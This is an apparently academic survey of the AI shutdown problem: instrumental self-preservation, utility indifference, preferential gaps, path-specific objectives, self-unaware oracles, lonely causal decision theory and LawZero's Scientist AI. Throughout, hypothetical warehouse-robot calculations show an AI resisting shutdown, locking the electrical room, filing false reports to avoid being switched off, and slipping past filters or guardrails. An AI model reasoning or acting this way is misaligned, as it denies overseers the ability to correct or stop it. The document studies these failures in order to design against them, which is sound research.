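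In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow goes further and denies that random desires generally favour survival. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has desires about complete possible worlds, which include both the result and how she reaches it. Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two complete plans, even if only one of them keeps Sia alive.

Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to preserve her desires in many decisions, to leave less to chance, and to make choices that can lead to more choices later. But he shows that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again if she survives. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, because she can stop before any one of the ten rounds or never stop. Ten of these plans begin with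 pulling the trigger, so if she is equally likely to adopt any of the eleven, she will probably pull it.

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that the proof compares the wrong things. In a world where early investment in technology gives an agent more control later, nearly all the best plans might begin with that investment, even if no single plan is favoured over a given rival. Gallow had replied to an earlier version of the objection that plans that gain control are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he did not know which effect would be larger.

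Tarsney and Gallow both ask what to expect of an agent when nobody knows its goals. The warehouse robot's designers know that it is supposed to move pallets, so they can directly work out its reasons for resisting. Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue still matters to them. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he doesn't try to get it because he would have to give up too much. Survival would likewise be useful to the robot, and whether it resists depends on how much it would have to give up.

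### When an indifferent robot resists

Suppose a task is worth V = 100 to the robot, which completes it with probability p = 0.9. The manager wants to switch the robot off and bring in a replacement that completes the task with probability q = 0.6. Resisting always succeeds, but it uses time and battery charge worth c = 5 to the robot. The robot places value w on survival itself.

If the robot complies, it can expect qV = 60, since the replacement's deliveries achieve its goal as well as its own would. If it resists, it can expect pV + w − c, which is 85 when w is zero. It therefore resists whenever

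(p − q)V + w > c.

| Replacement's chance of success (q) | Value of survival itself (w) | Gain from resisting, before cost | Result when resisting costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 30 | resists |
| 0.88 | 0 | 2 | complies |
| 0.88 | 10 | 12 | resists |
| 0.94 | 10 | 6 | resists |
| 0.98 | 0 | −8 | complies |

The robot resists the poor replacement even though it places no value on its own survival. When the replacement is almost as good as the robot, the robot complies at w = 0 and resists at w = 10. At w = 10 it even resists a replacement with a 94 percent chance of success, which is better than its own. Setting w to zero therefore eliminates resistance that does not serve the task, which here means all resistance to replacements with a success rate between 0.85 and 0.95.

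This range narrows as the task becomes more valuable, so the two robots behave almost identically in high-stakes work. If V is 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the robot with w = 0 resists any replacement below 0.8995, and the robot with w = 10 resists any below 0.9005.

The calculation also depends on what the robot believes. If it overrates itself and estimates p at 0.95, the gain from resisting the 0.88 replacement rises from 2 to 7, so it resists at w = 0. Mao's clause about uncertainty forbids this kind of bias, but he acknowledges that it is hard to measure whether a system is favouring itself or judging itself accurately.

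A mistaken goal is more serious, because it is often the manager's reason for shutting the robot down. Suppose the robot has learned to move pallets as fast as possible, whatever it breaks, and the replacement has the corrected goal of moving them safely. The robot judges the replacement by the old goal, so the replacement might score q = 0.1. The gain from resisting is then 80, so giving the robot's survival no value does little to prevent resistance when people most need the off switch.

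Greater ability can change the robot's behaviour without changing its values. Suppose that resistance succeeds with probability r and that the replacement takes over otherwise. The robot resists when r times the gain exceeds c. With the poor replacement, the expected gain is 3 when r = 0.1, so the robot complies, and 6 when r = 0.2, so it resists. A designer who saw only the weaker robot might think it complied because it places no value on its own survival.

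Human Progress proposes goals that apply only while the system is running and remain subject to further instructions. Their effect depends heavily on how designers write them. If the robot counts only the pallets it moves itself while it is on, it gives the replacement's work no value, so q is effectively zero and the gain from resisting the shutdown rises to 90. The essay also suggests setting the reward to zero if the system resists. This works only if the robot thinks detection is likely enough. If people detect resistance with probability d, resisting is worth 90(1 − d) − 5, which is more than the 60 for complying when d is below about 0.28.

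### Compensation for shutdown

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Giving survival zero weight does not meet the second requirement, even when the robot complies with shutdown. With the 0.98 replacement, the robot expects to gain 8 from its own shutdown, so it has a reason to press the button itself if doing so would lose it less than 8.

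His theorems suggest that the difficulty extends beyond this example. Agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Agents patient enough to be useful will also accept losses now to control whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. These results depend on conditions on the agent's preferences and planning, so any design that targets the instrumental part of self-preservation has to violate at least one of those conditions.

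Mao proposes scoring each episode of work separately, so that the robot gains nothing by being present in later ones. If an episode is one shift, a robot switched off between shifts has no remaining task to protect. But a shutdown during a shift still threatens the rest of that shift's work. The robot also has less reason to do anything that brings benefits only next week, such as reorganising the shelves. This is the trade-off with patience that Thornley describes.

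Mao would also reward the system for being replaceable and for helping with its own shutdown. He claims that this, together with episodic scoring, removes the goal-based motive for deception. A fixed reward does not reliably remove that motive. Suppose the robot gets 30 points for being shut down. With the 0.6 replacement, shutdown is worth 60 + 30 = 90 and resistance is worth 85, so the robot complies. With a replacement at 0.5, shutdown is worth only 80, so the robot resists. With the replacement at 0.88, shutdown is worth 118 and staying on is worth 90, so the robot has a reason to get itself switched off.

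Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts to the situation. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues examined it in 2015 in the paper that Thornley credits with setting out the shutdown problem. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives a correction equal to the reward it would have expected without the press minus the reward it expects after the press. The correction is 30 with the 0.6 replacement, 2 with the 0.88 replacement, and −8 with the 0.98 replacement. The robot therefore expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to give up even one point to influence the button.

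The robot also has no reason to give up even one point to keep the button working. If the cable frays and a repair would take a minute, the robot does not fix it. If the robot builds a helper, nothing in the objective favours giving the helper an off switch. Soares and colleagues wanted more than this. According to Thornley, their notion of corrigibility requires an agent to let people modify it, to repair the button, and to keep doing both as it modifies itself and creates other agents.

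A second failure is that the formula makes the robot plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Because the correction makes the two branches equal in value, the expected value of any plan is its expected value if nobody presses the button. The robot may leave a heavy pallet raised on its forks at two o'clock, even though it knows the manager always switches it off then, because it chooses its plan based on the branch where it stays on and can lower the pallet later.

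The same formula can encourage gambles. Suppose a careful plan moves 100 pallets, while a reckless plan is equally likely to move 150 or topple a shelf, and the manager presses the button if a shelf falls. When nobody presses the button, the reckless plan moves 150 pallets. The correction makes the case where the manager presses it worth 150 too, so the robot chooses the reckless plan. Designers can prevent this by computing the correction from what would happen if somebody had disconnected the button, including the shelf falling. The robot would still neglect the cable and ignore its two o'clock shutdown.

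### Incomplete preferences

Indifference is also fragile because, as Thornley points out, any improvement to one of two options, however small, makes an indifferent agent prefer it. If the correction is slightly wrong, the robot again has a preference about the button. Thornley contrasts indifference with a preferential gap, where an agent prefers neither option and a small improvement to one may not change that. Someone who cannot choose between a career as a nurse and a career as a carpenter will probably remain undecided if the carpenter's job pays ten dollars more.

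Thornley's own design uses such gaps. The agent has preferences only between courses of events in which it is shut down at the same time. The warehouse robot would prefer moving 100 pallets to moving 80 before a two o'clock shutdown, but it would have no preference between moving 100 before a shutdown at two and 300 before a shutdown at ten. The 30 points that made the original robot resist came from comparing staying on with being shut down, and the new robot does not make that comparison.

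Under uncertainty, the agent needs a further rule, which is not to choose an option that is worse than another for some shutdown times and better for none. Suppose that blocking the button takes ten minutes, so the robot moves five fewer pallets whether the shutdown comes at two or at ten. Blocking makes the later shutdown more likely, but it is worse for each shutdown time considered separately, so the robot does not do it. The robot can still work hard, because moving more pallets is better at every shutdown time.

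This protection works only if resisting shutdown would make the robot move fewer pallets. If blocking the button doesn't slow its work, the robot has no reason to avoid blocking it. If the quickest route for its pallets happens to block the button, the robot has a reason to take that route, because it then moves more pallets no matter when it is shut down. As with utility indifference, nothing in this design makes the robot repair the cable.

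The gaps may also be unstable. Suppose the robot holds plan A+ (101 pallets by two o'clock) and somebody offers to swap it for plan B (300 by ten). The robot has no preference between them, so it may accept, and then may swap B for plan A (100 by two). It now has A, although it prefers A+ to A. A robot can avoid this loss by remembering what it has given up and refusing the last swap. But training that penalises such losses might instead teach it to rank A+, B and A in a single order, and a robot that ranks different shutdown times can again have a reason to resist shutdown. Designers have to train a learned system to have the gaps because they can't write them in directly, and Thornley expects any solution to the shutdown problem to include a training method as well as a proof.

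### Ignoring one causal route

Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, change which effects of an action count. The designers draw a causal diagram of the warehouse. Blocking the button affects deliveries in two ways. It takes time, which loses 5 deliveries, and it keeps the robot running, which gains 30. The designers mark the robot's running status as a variable that the robot should have no incentive to control, and the objective then ignores every effect that passes through that variable.

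To score a plan, they first work out what the running status would be if the robot took some default action, such as leaving the button alone. By default the manager presses the button and the replacement takes over, which is worth 60. They then score the blocking plan as if the status were still "off", which gives 60 − 5 = 55, so the robot leaves the button alone. With the 0.98 replacement, it also has no reason to press the button itself, because pressing it would not change its score. The default includes the forecast shutdown at two o'clock, so the robot has a reason to lower its forks before then, unlike the robot with utility indifference.

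This removes the robot's incentive to control whether it keeps running, but it does not stop the robot from affecting this as a side effect of other actions. If driving over the button's cable saves a minute, the robot drives over it, because losing the button does not count against the plan. Designers who want the robot to protect the cable have to add that as a separate goal.

The method also needs an accurate and complete causal diagram. In the example of the stock database, the robot's controller ran on rack 12, so the robot stayed on only while the rack had power. If the diagram leaves out this connection, the gain from staying on passes through "rack 12 has power", which nobody marked, and the incentive remains. The designers must also choose the default. If they choose the robot's usual behaviour, and the robot usually parks against the door of the electrical room, the default already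 obstructs shutdown.

### Banning one's own existence as a planning variable

Mao addresses the instrumental reason with the Truncated Self-Reference Constraint, which removes "I continue to exist" from the variables the system may use in planning. He chooses this over giving the system a stronger preference for being shut down because a good enough reason can outweigh any preference. The system would still judge shutdowns and replacements by their effect on its goal, but it would not treat its own operation as a resource to preserve.

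It is hard to see how a planner could do both. In the shutdown calculation, p is the chance of success if this robot stays on and q is the chance if it doesn't. A robot that may not use the difference between p and q has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also can't work out that a better replacement would serve its goal. Mao's archive example has the same problem. The system there resists a poorly justified shutdown because its continued operation serves the goal. The definition of existential indifference permits this reasoning, but the constraint forbids it because the system has to treat its continued operation as a variable.

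The planner also has to assume something about whether the robot will be running. If it always assumes "on", its plans don't account for any coming shutdown. If it always assumes "off", no plan moves any pallets. It could use a fixed forecast that its own actions cannot change, but this is close to a path-specific objective and has the same weaknesses.

A capable planner could also get round the ban in the way Mao concedes, by planning for its survival under another name. In his 2008 conference talk, Omohundro gave a similar warning about trying to stop a system from rewriting its own code. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build another agent to run the changed code, or add a layer on top of its program and make the changes there.

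Mao suggests repairing the ban by defining it functionally, so that it excludes any planning variable that varies with the system's operating status, whatever the variable is called. In the warehouse, the number of pallets moved varies with whether the robot is on, so a strict ban would exclude the robot's actual goal. A looser ban would need a way to separate harmless correlations from dangerous ones. Mao leaves this as an open problem, along with whether the constraint would survive if the system improved itself.

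He also warns against making the system value its own indifference, because it would then have something to protect and might resist any modification that threatened to make it care about survival. He wants designers to build indifference in as a fixed property and to watch from outside for signs that it is weakening. This avoids the paradox, but the system's indifference then depends entirely on its structure and on the people monitoring it.

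### Whether it would be wrong to build such a system

Some philosophers object to designing a system to place no value on its own survival. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI system deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, its designers should give it an appropriate sense of its own worth. One of their cases is a conscious space probe designed to delight in flying into the Sun for the sake of science. The probe has no complaint, but they object that its makers created something valuable and arranged for it to destroy itself without appreciating what it was giving up.

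The objection applies only to systems with that kind of moral standing. If the warehouse robot experiences nothing and has no interests, setting w to zero doesn't wrong it. Thornley, citing work by Schwitzgebel and Garza, also notes that shutting agents down may raise ethical issues.

Mao considers whether existential indifference would harm an AI system, though he does not reply to Schwitzgebel and Garza by name. He models the design on the state of mind of people who have given up their attachment to their own future, including people who are suicidal. He argues that the design leaves out the suffering that produces this state in humans, and that a system that never had the attachment would not feel its absence, any more than a calculator feels the absence of boredom. He also doubts that wanting to survive is essential to wellbeing, and points to Buddhist, Stoic and Taoist traditions that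 describe a looser attachment to oneself as liberating. He recommends more research on the question as AI systems become more capable.

These replies mostly concern whether the system would suffer or fare badly, but Schwitzgebel and Garza object to the space probe even though it is happy. The comparison with contemplative traditions is also imperfect, because a Buddhist monk becomes detached through years of practice and can give up his detachment, whereas the probe's makers chose its detachment before it existed.

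A being can value its life and still risk it, as a firefighter does when she enters a burning building. An AI system that places some value on its own survival could therefore still accept shutdown, but designers would have to secure its compliance in another way. With w = 10 and the replacement at 0.88, the robot complies only if the penalty for resisting is at least 12. Designers would have to add 7 to the penalty, for instance by guarding the button better, or give the robot a commitment to obey that does not depend on the calculation.

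## Leaving the self or other minds out of the world model

Mao's planning ban applies to a system that knows it exists. Other designers would prefer a system without that knowledge, and every such design relies on the claim that a system cannot deliberately protect something it has no concept of.

### The self-unaware oracle

Steve Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) applies this claim to oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. The model may still contain information about the machine the system runs on. In his example, an oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and learns from news stories that an AI project is using it. The oracle never concludes "that project is me", because nothing in its model corresponds to "me".

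To build the oracle, designers take a large body of data, such as the contents of the internet, hide parts of it, and train a system to predict the hidden parts from the rest. The resulting model assigns probabilities to possible courses of events. An ordinary program then searches the model. To find a cure for cancer, it looks for the most probable scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. The scenario might describe a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y. The program writes this to disk and stops, and people then try the combination.

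Byrnes saw that a scenario could leave out something important, such as that the "cure" starts a plague. He would reject extremely improbable scenarios and ask follow-up questions, such as how the therapy affects lifespan.

A problem can arise with a second query. Suppose the oracle has produced a cure for cancer, newspapers have reported it widely, and somebody now asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The most likely scenario may be that scientists in Mexico consult their oracle. The oracle must then predict its own answer from the outside, and if it wrongly predicts a manipulative answer, it will give one. Byrnes thought this error very unlikely, but he would still limit the query to discoveries by people with no access to an AI oracle.

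Byrnes also hoped that designers could prove a system is self-unaware by marking some variables as belonging to the world model and others as self-knowledge, then checking that the two never mix. This amounts to Goguen and Meseguer's non-interference, with the system's own processing as the forbidden source, so it has the same difficulty with information flowing by routes the designers didn't notice. One example he gives is a race condition, an error that makes a program's result depend on the timing of its parts and so could leak facts about the hardware into the world model.

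Trained networks can use information about their own processing. Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI, disturbed the internal activity of several language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters during one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models easily located the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. The answer was not in the text, so they must have obtained it from their own activity, though nobody had tried to make these models self-unaware.

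### Objections to the oracle

One commenter on Byrnes's post agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but argued that nobody knows how to build one. Representing its own effects on the world often helps a system predict the world, so training for accuracy may produce a self-model even if its designers didn't include one.

Byrnes first claimed that any system that takes inputs, does a deterministic computation and gives an output is self-unaware, but he withdrew this because it did not fit his own definition. He also gave the example of an idealised computer that searches all computable predictors for the one that best explains the data, but later accepted that the search can lack a self-concept while the predictor it finds has one. The same is true of a training procedure and the neural network it produces.

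Removing the self-concept afterwards is no easier. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes, 2023) suggests either finding the concept inside the network and deleting it, or censoring the training data. It warns that a system might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Another commenter on Byrnes's post had worked for a company that removed personal details from customer data to a legally acceptable standard. The company later found that it could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people on average.

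A different objection is that self-preservation does not need a self-concept. Evolution has no model of itself, yet it has filled the world with things that go on evolving. Byrnes replied by distinguishing two kinds of optimisation. In bacteria, a useful change arises by chance and then becomes more common, whereas people can choose a useful action from the start because they foresee its result. He conceded that the first kind can occur in any system, but argued that only the second is unusually dangerous and that it requires a system to know how its computations relate to the physical world.

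Selection can nevertheless produce resistance to shutdown in robots that have no concept of themselves. Suppose a company runs 100 such robots in a warehouse, and 10 of them happen to park against the door of the electrical room. Each month, electricians retire half of the robots they can switch off, which excludes those 10. After four months, about 6 of the other 90 are left, along with all 10 that block the door. If the company copies the parking routine of the surviving robots into new ones, the habit spreads. A commenter described the same process among oracles, where the projects that remain are those whose predictions happen to favour their survival. In both cases, people choose which systems to keep, so they can stop the selection if they notice it, but leaving the self out of the world model doesn't help them notice or stop it.

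Two weeks after the original post, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". He now thought it might make the world model worse, because it helps a system to know how it came to believe something. He also thought an oracle could be safe without it if people fixed the training data in advance, froze the model after training, let it only answer questions, and asked only about imagined worlds without advanced AI. Training would then reward the model for predicting data that already existed, not for making future data easier to predict. Byrnes later became less confident of this argument, and a note now at the top of the post says he is no longer excited about the approach.

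One reply to the 2019 proposal explains the danger better by attributing it to agency. An agent has a set of available actions, a model of what would happen after each one, and a rule for choosing among them by their predicted results. A system that chooses its outputs this way is an agent even if its memory doesn't contain the sentence "I am running on this computer", and adding that sentence to a system's memory doesn't make it an agent.

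### Agents without a self

Byrnes limited his proposal to oracles because he expected an agent to start modelling itself as soon as it acted. A 2023 proposal for "selfless agents" is meant to detect such self-models as they appear in agents built on language models.

The language model generates a thought. A second call to the same model checks whether the thought refers to the system itself, and if it does, the program discards the thought and generates another. Using one model for both jobs is meant to ensure that if a self-reference is too well hidden for the checker to detect, the model also won't understand it when it reads the thought later.

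The author concedes that this filter misses what he calls instinctual self-preservation. For example, "Prevent internet outages" doesn't mention the agent but may keep it running. The agent therefore also has to explain each action, and the program checks the explanation for self-reference. Accepted explanations go into a long-term memory from which nothing can be deleted. After every action, the program inspects this memory and terminates the agent if it finds a self-reference.

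The memory is supposed to make repeated evasion unlikely. If each check misses a self-reference 20 percent of the time, the chance of missing all five in a set of five is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. But this assumes the errors are independent, and a model that fails once to recognise "the unit on dock 4" as the robot will probably fail again. An instruction to keep that unit charged also protects the robot, whether or not the model identifies the unit as the robot in any call.

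The author acknowledges several other gaps. An opponent could destroy the agent by making it aware of itself. The method does not suit machines such as cars, which often have to understand their own situation. The method also does not prevent an agent from seeking power to complete its task, or from building a second agent without the restriction. Two agents could also protect each other, each believing that the other is guarding some third machine. The proposal includes no experiment, so nobody knows how often real models would get past the checks.

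*No-self as an alignment target* (2025) would keep the self-concept but change its content. The post proposes adding "no-self", a term from Buddhism, to the common aims of training language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model would regard itself as ceasing to exist whenever it produces the marker that ends a text, but would still produce it when appropriate. Researchers could test this by giving a model prompts that strongly encourage a sense of self and counting how much text it produces before stopping. Most current models keep no state between conversations and are already impermanent, so the post suggests testing larger systems that add a memory.

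This is a training target, so the architecture does not guarantee the result. According to one reply, training a model to have no self may make it think about its self more. Another reply contains the standard objection that an agent with no fear of dying may still resist permanent shutdown to achieve its aims. An agent with no self-concept still has that reason to resist. For example, a robot that wants pallets moved and knows that a switch stops them from moving has a reason to guard the switch, even if it never learns which machine the switch controls.

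### Leaving out other minds

The robot needs some understanding of people to resist shutdown by deceiving or persuading them, so designers could exclude models of other minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this idea, an AI that carries out limited tasks and is forbidden to model minds in more detail than an approved class of models permits. It could be excellent at engineering but unable to manipulate its programmers psychologically. The restriction would also prevent it from reasoning about distant superintelligences and from simulating a person in such detail that the simulation could suffer.

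Arbital considers two ways to build it. The AI could detect when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and switch to one of the approved models. Or its designers could use only algorithms they understand, forbid self-improvement, and approve each new subject it may model. The second way needs constant human attention, and people couldn't approve subjects fast enough if the AI opened a new one every second.

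The first way needs a reliable test for whether the AI is modelling a person, and the test must also cover things that people partly affect. In the warehouse, that includes nearly everything. Pallets arrive when drivers bring them, and the lights go out when the last worker leaves. A robot that learns to predict the lights has learned something about the worker. Excluding such predictions would leave the robot unable to plan its evening work, but allowing them would let it learn when nobody is watching.

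Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) discusses the wider case for AI systems without models of people. One advantage is that human approval is better evidence that such a system's work is good. Suppose an AI designs a new layout for the warehouse, and the manager likes it. If the AI has no model of managers, her approval is fairly good evidence that the layout works. If it has a detailed model of what managers like, the layout may have won her approval without being any good. But an AI without such a model may also put the heaviest pallets on the top shelf, because its world model doesn't include people's dislike of having heavy things above their heads.

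A sceptical reply to the Arbital article argues that probably no one would accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety. It also questions the benefit, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a strong objection to relying on the restriction alone, but a weaker one to using it as an extra precaution, since manipulating people is one of the easier ways for a faulty system to escape correction.

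### Lonely causal decision theory

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), proposed in 2021, lets an agent model other minds but makes it choose as if its actions had no effect on them. Suppose the warehouse robot has broken a pallet and has to file a report at noon. The supervisor will then decide whether to switch it off for the afternoon. It delivers 100 pallets if it stays on and none if she switches it off. She switches it off with probability 0.9 after an honest report and 0.1 after a false one. Making up a false report takes time in the morning, so the robot delivers one fewer pallet.

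An ordinary planner expects 0.1 × 100 = 10 deliveries from honesty and 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 from lying, so it lies. An LCDT planner ignores the report's effect on the supervisor's decision, so it uses the same forecast for both reports. If the forecast is an even chance of shutdown, it expects 50 deliveries from honesty and 49 from lying. Whatever the forecast, it expects one fewer delivery from lying, so the robot tells the truth. The rule removes the benefit of any lie that works by changing what somebody does, and the designers don't have to define deception.

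Now suppose the robot can also lock the electrical room before noon, which would keep the supervisor from reaching the switch but would mean 5 fewer deliveries.

| Option | Ordinary planner | LCDT planner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 10 | 50 |
| False report | 89 | 49 |
| Honest report, locked door | 95 | 95 |

The LCDT robot locks the door. Its world model treats the supervisor's decision as unaffected by the robot's actions, but still includes the fact that her decision has no effect if the door is locked. The causal path from the lock to the power supply does not pass through anyone's mind, so LCDT leaves it in the model and gives no protection against physical obstruction.

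It also rules out harmless influence. The robot never asks a worker to clear an aisle, because it calculates that the request would take time and change nothing. It cannot usefully warn anyone of a fire either. If the rule counts the robot's later self as another agent, the robot also calculates no benefit from leaving itself a note about which pallets it has checked.

The designers have to decide what counts as an agent. If a scheduling program can switch the robot off and the designers have not marked it as an agent, the robot has the ordinary incentive to deceive the program. If they mark too many things as agents, such as every automatic door, the robot cannot plan a route through the building.

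LCDT fits oracles better than robots. An oracle that only gives predictions normally affects the world through the people who read them, so Rubi and Johannes equate following LCDT with consequence-blindness, the property they want. A consequence-blind oracle ignores any connection between its choice of prediction and the world it is predicting. They consider consequence-blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they do not know how to train for it.

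### Scientist AI

In June 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero to build such a predictor. According to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he wants a system that understands the world and makes statistical predictions but can't act independently. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones.

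LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into affordances (the ways a system can affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. The design limits affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. It does not require the AI to be ignorant of itself. The 2025 paper suggested having the AI predict events in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. The later design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the predictor to forecast what will happen if people see its answers. The designers keep the concept of the predictor's influence but try to exclude any stake in its effects.

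Training starts with sorting the data. Direct measurements, computer outputs and proven results count as facts, while almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. A Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth accelerates upwards is recorded as a claim the society made in 2025, and even "Hello!" becomes the fact that a certain person said hello. Text in which a character begs not to die is therefore recorded as something a writer wrote. Mao thinks ordinary language models acquire self-preserving behaviour by learning to continue such text.

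The predictor then learns to explain the records. Whenever somebody has claimed X, the possible explanations must include X being true and X being false. If hundreds of unconnected people report a flood, a real flood explains their reports better than each person having made it up separately. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

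The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed starting assumption and fixed data. The training objective reaches zero only when the match is exact. Under a requirement LawZero calls consequence-invariance, no part of training may reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

In the paper's simplest example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. If the predictor gives an upward move a 70 percent chance, the chance becomes 70 percent, and the same holds for any forecast between 25 and 75 percent. A predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +5 by forecasting upward moves below 5 and downward moves above it, and all its forecasts would be accurate. Consequence-invariance rules out this pattern, because a predictor that favours upward moves at +3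 must favour downward moves equally at −3. Bengio and colleagues point out that it still allows steering towards zero from both sides. They require the training process to have this kind of symmetry, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly have lopsided errors.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the predictor never learns to imitate the self-preserving or deceptive patterns in human writing. However, the technical paper only lists requirements for the program that sorts the data, without giving a finished algorithm. It also assumes, subject to testing, that the predictor will learn to distinguish "X is true" from "people say X" in areas with few measured facts. The predictor also has to model scheming to explain a schemer's letters well, so it still has the knowledge needed to write such letters even though sorting the data removes the direct training to do so.

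### The safety bound

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it raises the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The proof groups predictors into bands according to how well they meet the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At any point in training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is then at most C × R. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these shares, so

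probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the upper limit is 1, so there is no guarantee.

The safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false safety judgments that fit together, and random errors rarely do. They argue that C is small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the resulting chance of danger as extremely small under clearly stated conditions.

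R is hard to measure because the bands that matter contain only networks that predict well, and a random network almost never does. The argument for a small R is also weaker if errors share a cause. Neural networks use the same internal features to answer many questions, so one fault in how a network represents a hazard could make it underestimate that hazard thousands of times. Those errors would form a consistent pattern even though nothing in the network was aiming at harm. Bengio and colleagues consider a hidden optimiser in the network's weights, and reply that it would have to appear in the Explainer's explanations or keep up a pattern of errors that training would penalise. They acknowledge that the network may hold beliefs it cannot express in language.

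Safety here is also relative to the Bayesian posterior. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, even an honest, perfect predictor will classify it as harmless. The theorem does not cover this case, deliberate misuse, or interactions among several predictors. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

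### Predictions that change the world

A predictor that takes no actions still affects events when people act on its predictions. Suppose investors trust an oracle's forecast of whether a share price will rise tomorrow. If the oracle puts the chance of a rise above 50 percent, they buy, and the price has a 70 percent chance of rising. Otherwise they sell, and the chance is 2 percent. Forecasts of 70 percent and 2 percent would therefore each be correct if published.

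The data don't determine which forecast to publish, but a reward for accuracy can. The expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the 70 percent forecast and 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, for the 2 percent forecast. An oracle that chooses forecasts for their later accuracy will therefore publish the 2 percent forecast and cause the fall, even though nobody gave it a goal about share prices. Rubi and Johannes warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

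One response is to have the system forecast what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Developers can train for this by hiding a small random share of forecasts until the outcome is known and training only on those. Such a forecast is useful to the warehouse manager because it describes the night shift she will get if she changes nothing. But people who want an answer will reword the question and ask again, so a hidden forecast may still influence events through a matching answer that they do see. The precaution can also fail when two companies run such oracles. Each oracle's forecast leaves out its own effect but accounts for the other's, so together they can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

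Asking an oracle about a world with no oracles would avoid this problem, and Byrnes recommended something close to it. Rubi and Johannes object that nobody knows how to train a system to answer such questions, and that the answers would describe a world too different from ours to be useful for some purposes. For example, an oracle whose answers assume a world without AI cannot recommend a good policy on AI.

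In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, the predictor estimates the chance of a rise in the share price for each forecast that the system might publish. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, then searches for a forecast that remains correct once people have seen it. If there are several, as with the share price, the scaffold chooses by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Sometimes no such forecast exists. Suppose drivers avoid a loading bay if the forecast chance of congestion is above 50 percent, and crowd in otherwise. The real chance is 10 percent when they avoid it and 90 percent when they crowd in. The most accurate forecast the scaffold can publish is 50 percent, which is 40 points too low.

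These rules are easier to check than a preference hidden in a network, but applying them still means choosing between futures. Rubi and Johannes pointed out that selecting the forecast that is better for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values, which oracles were supposed to avoid. The guardrail has a similar problem, since somebody has to define the harm it is meant to detect. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

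A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that has them. Suppose a programmer connects the warehouse robot to a perfect Scientist AI. For every command the robot could carry out, the program uses the predictor to forecast how many pallets will be in place by evening, then sends the command with the highest forecast. None of the forecasts is skewed toward a preferred result. But when the manager comes to replace the robot with the weaker model, the forecast is highest for locking the electrical room, so the program sends that command. The guardrail will stop this only if somebody has listed obstructing a shutdown among the harms.

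## The argument that a disposition is not a removable part

Suppose somebody does list locking the electrical room as a harm. The guardrail blocks that command, and the program sends the command with the next-highest forecast, which might be to stack pallets against the door. Sceptics about exclusion expect this to happen repeatedly. In their view, resistance to shutdown comes from the robot's aim together with the layout of the building, so designers cannot find it in the robot and remove it.

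### The nearest unblocked strategy

The stacked pallets are an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers add a penalty they think covers everything bad about a system's top-ranked option, the new top-ranked option is often the most similar one that escapes the penalty.

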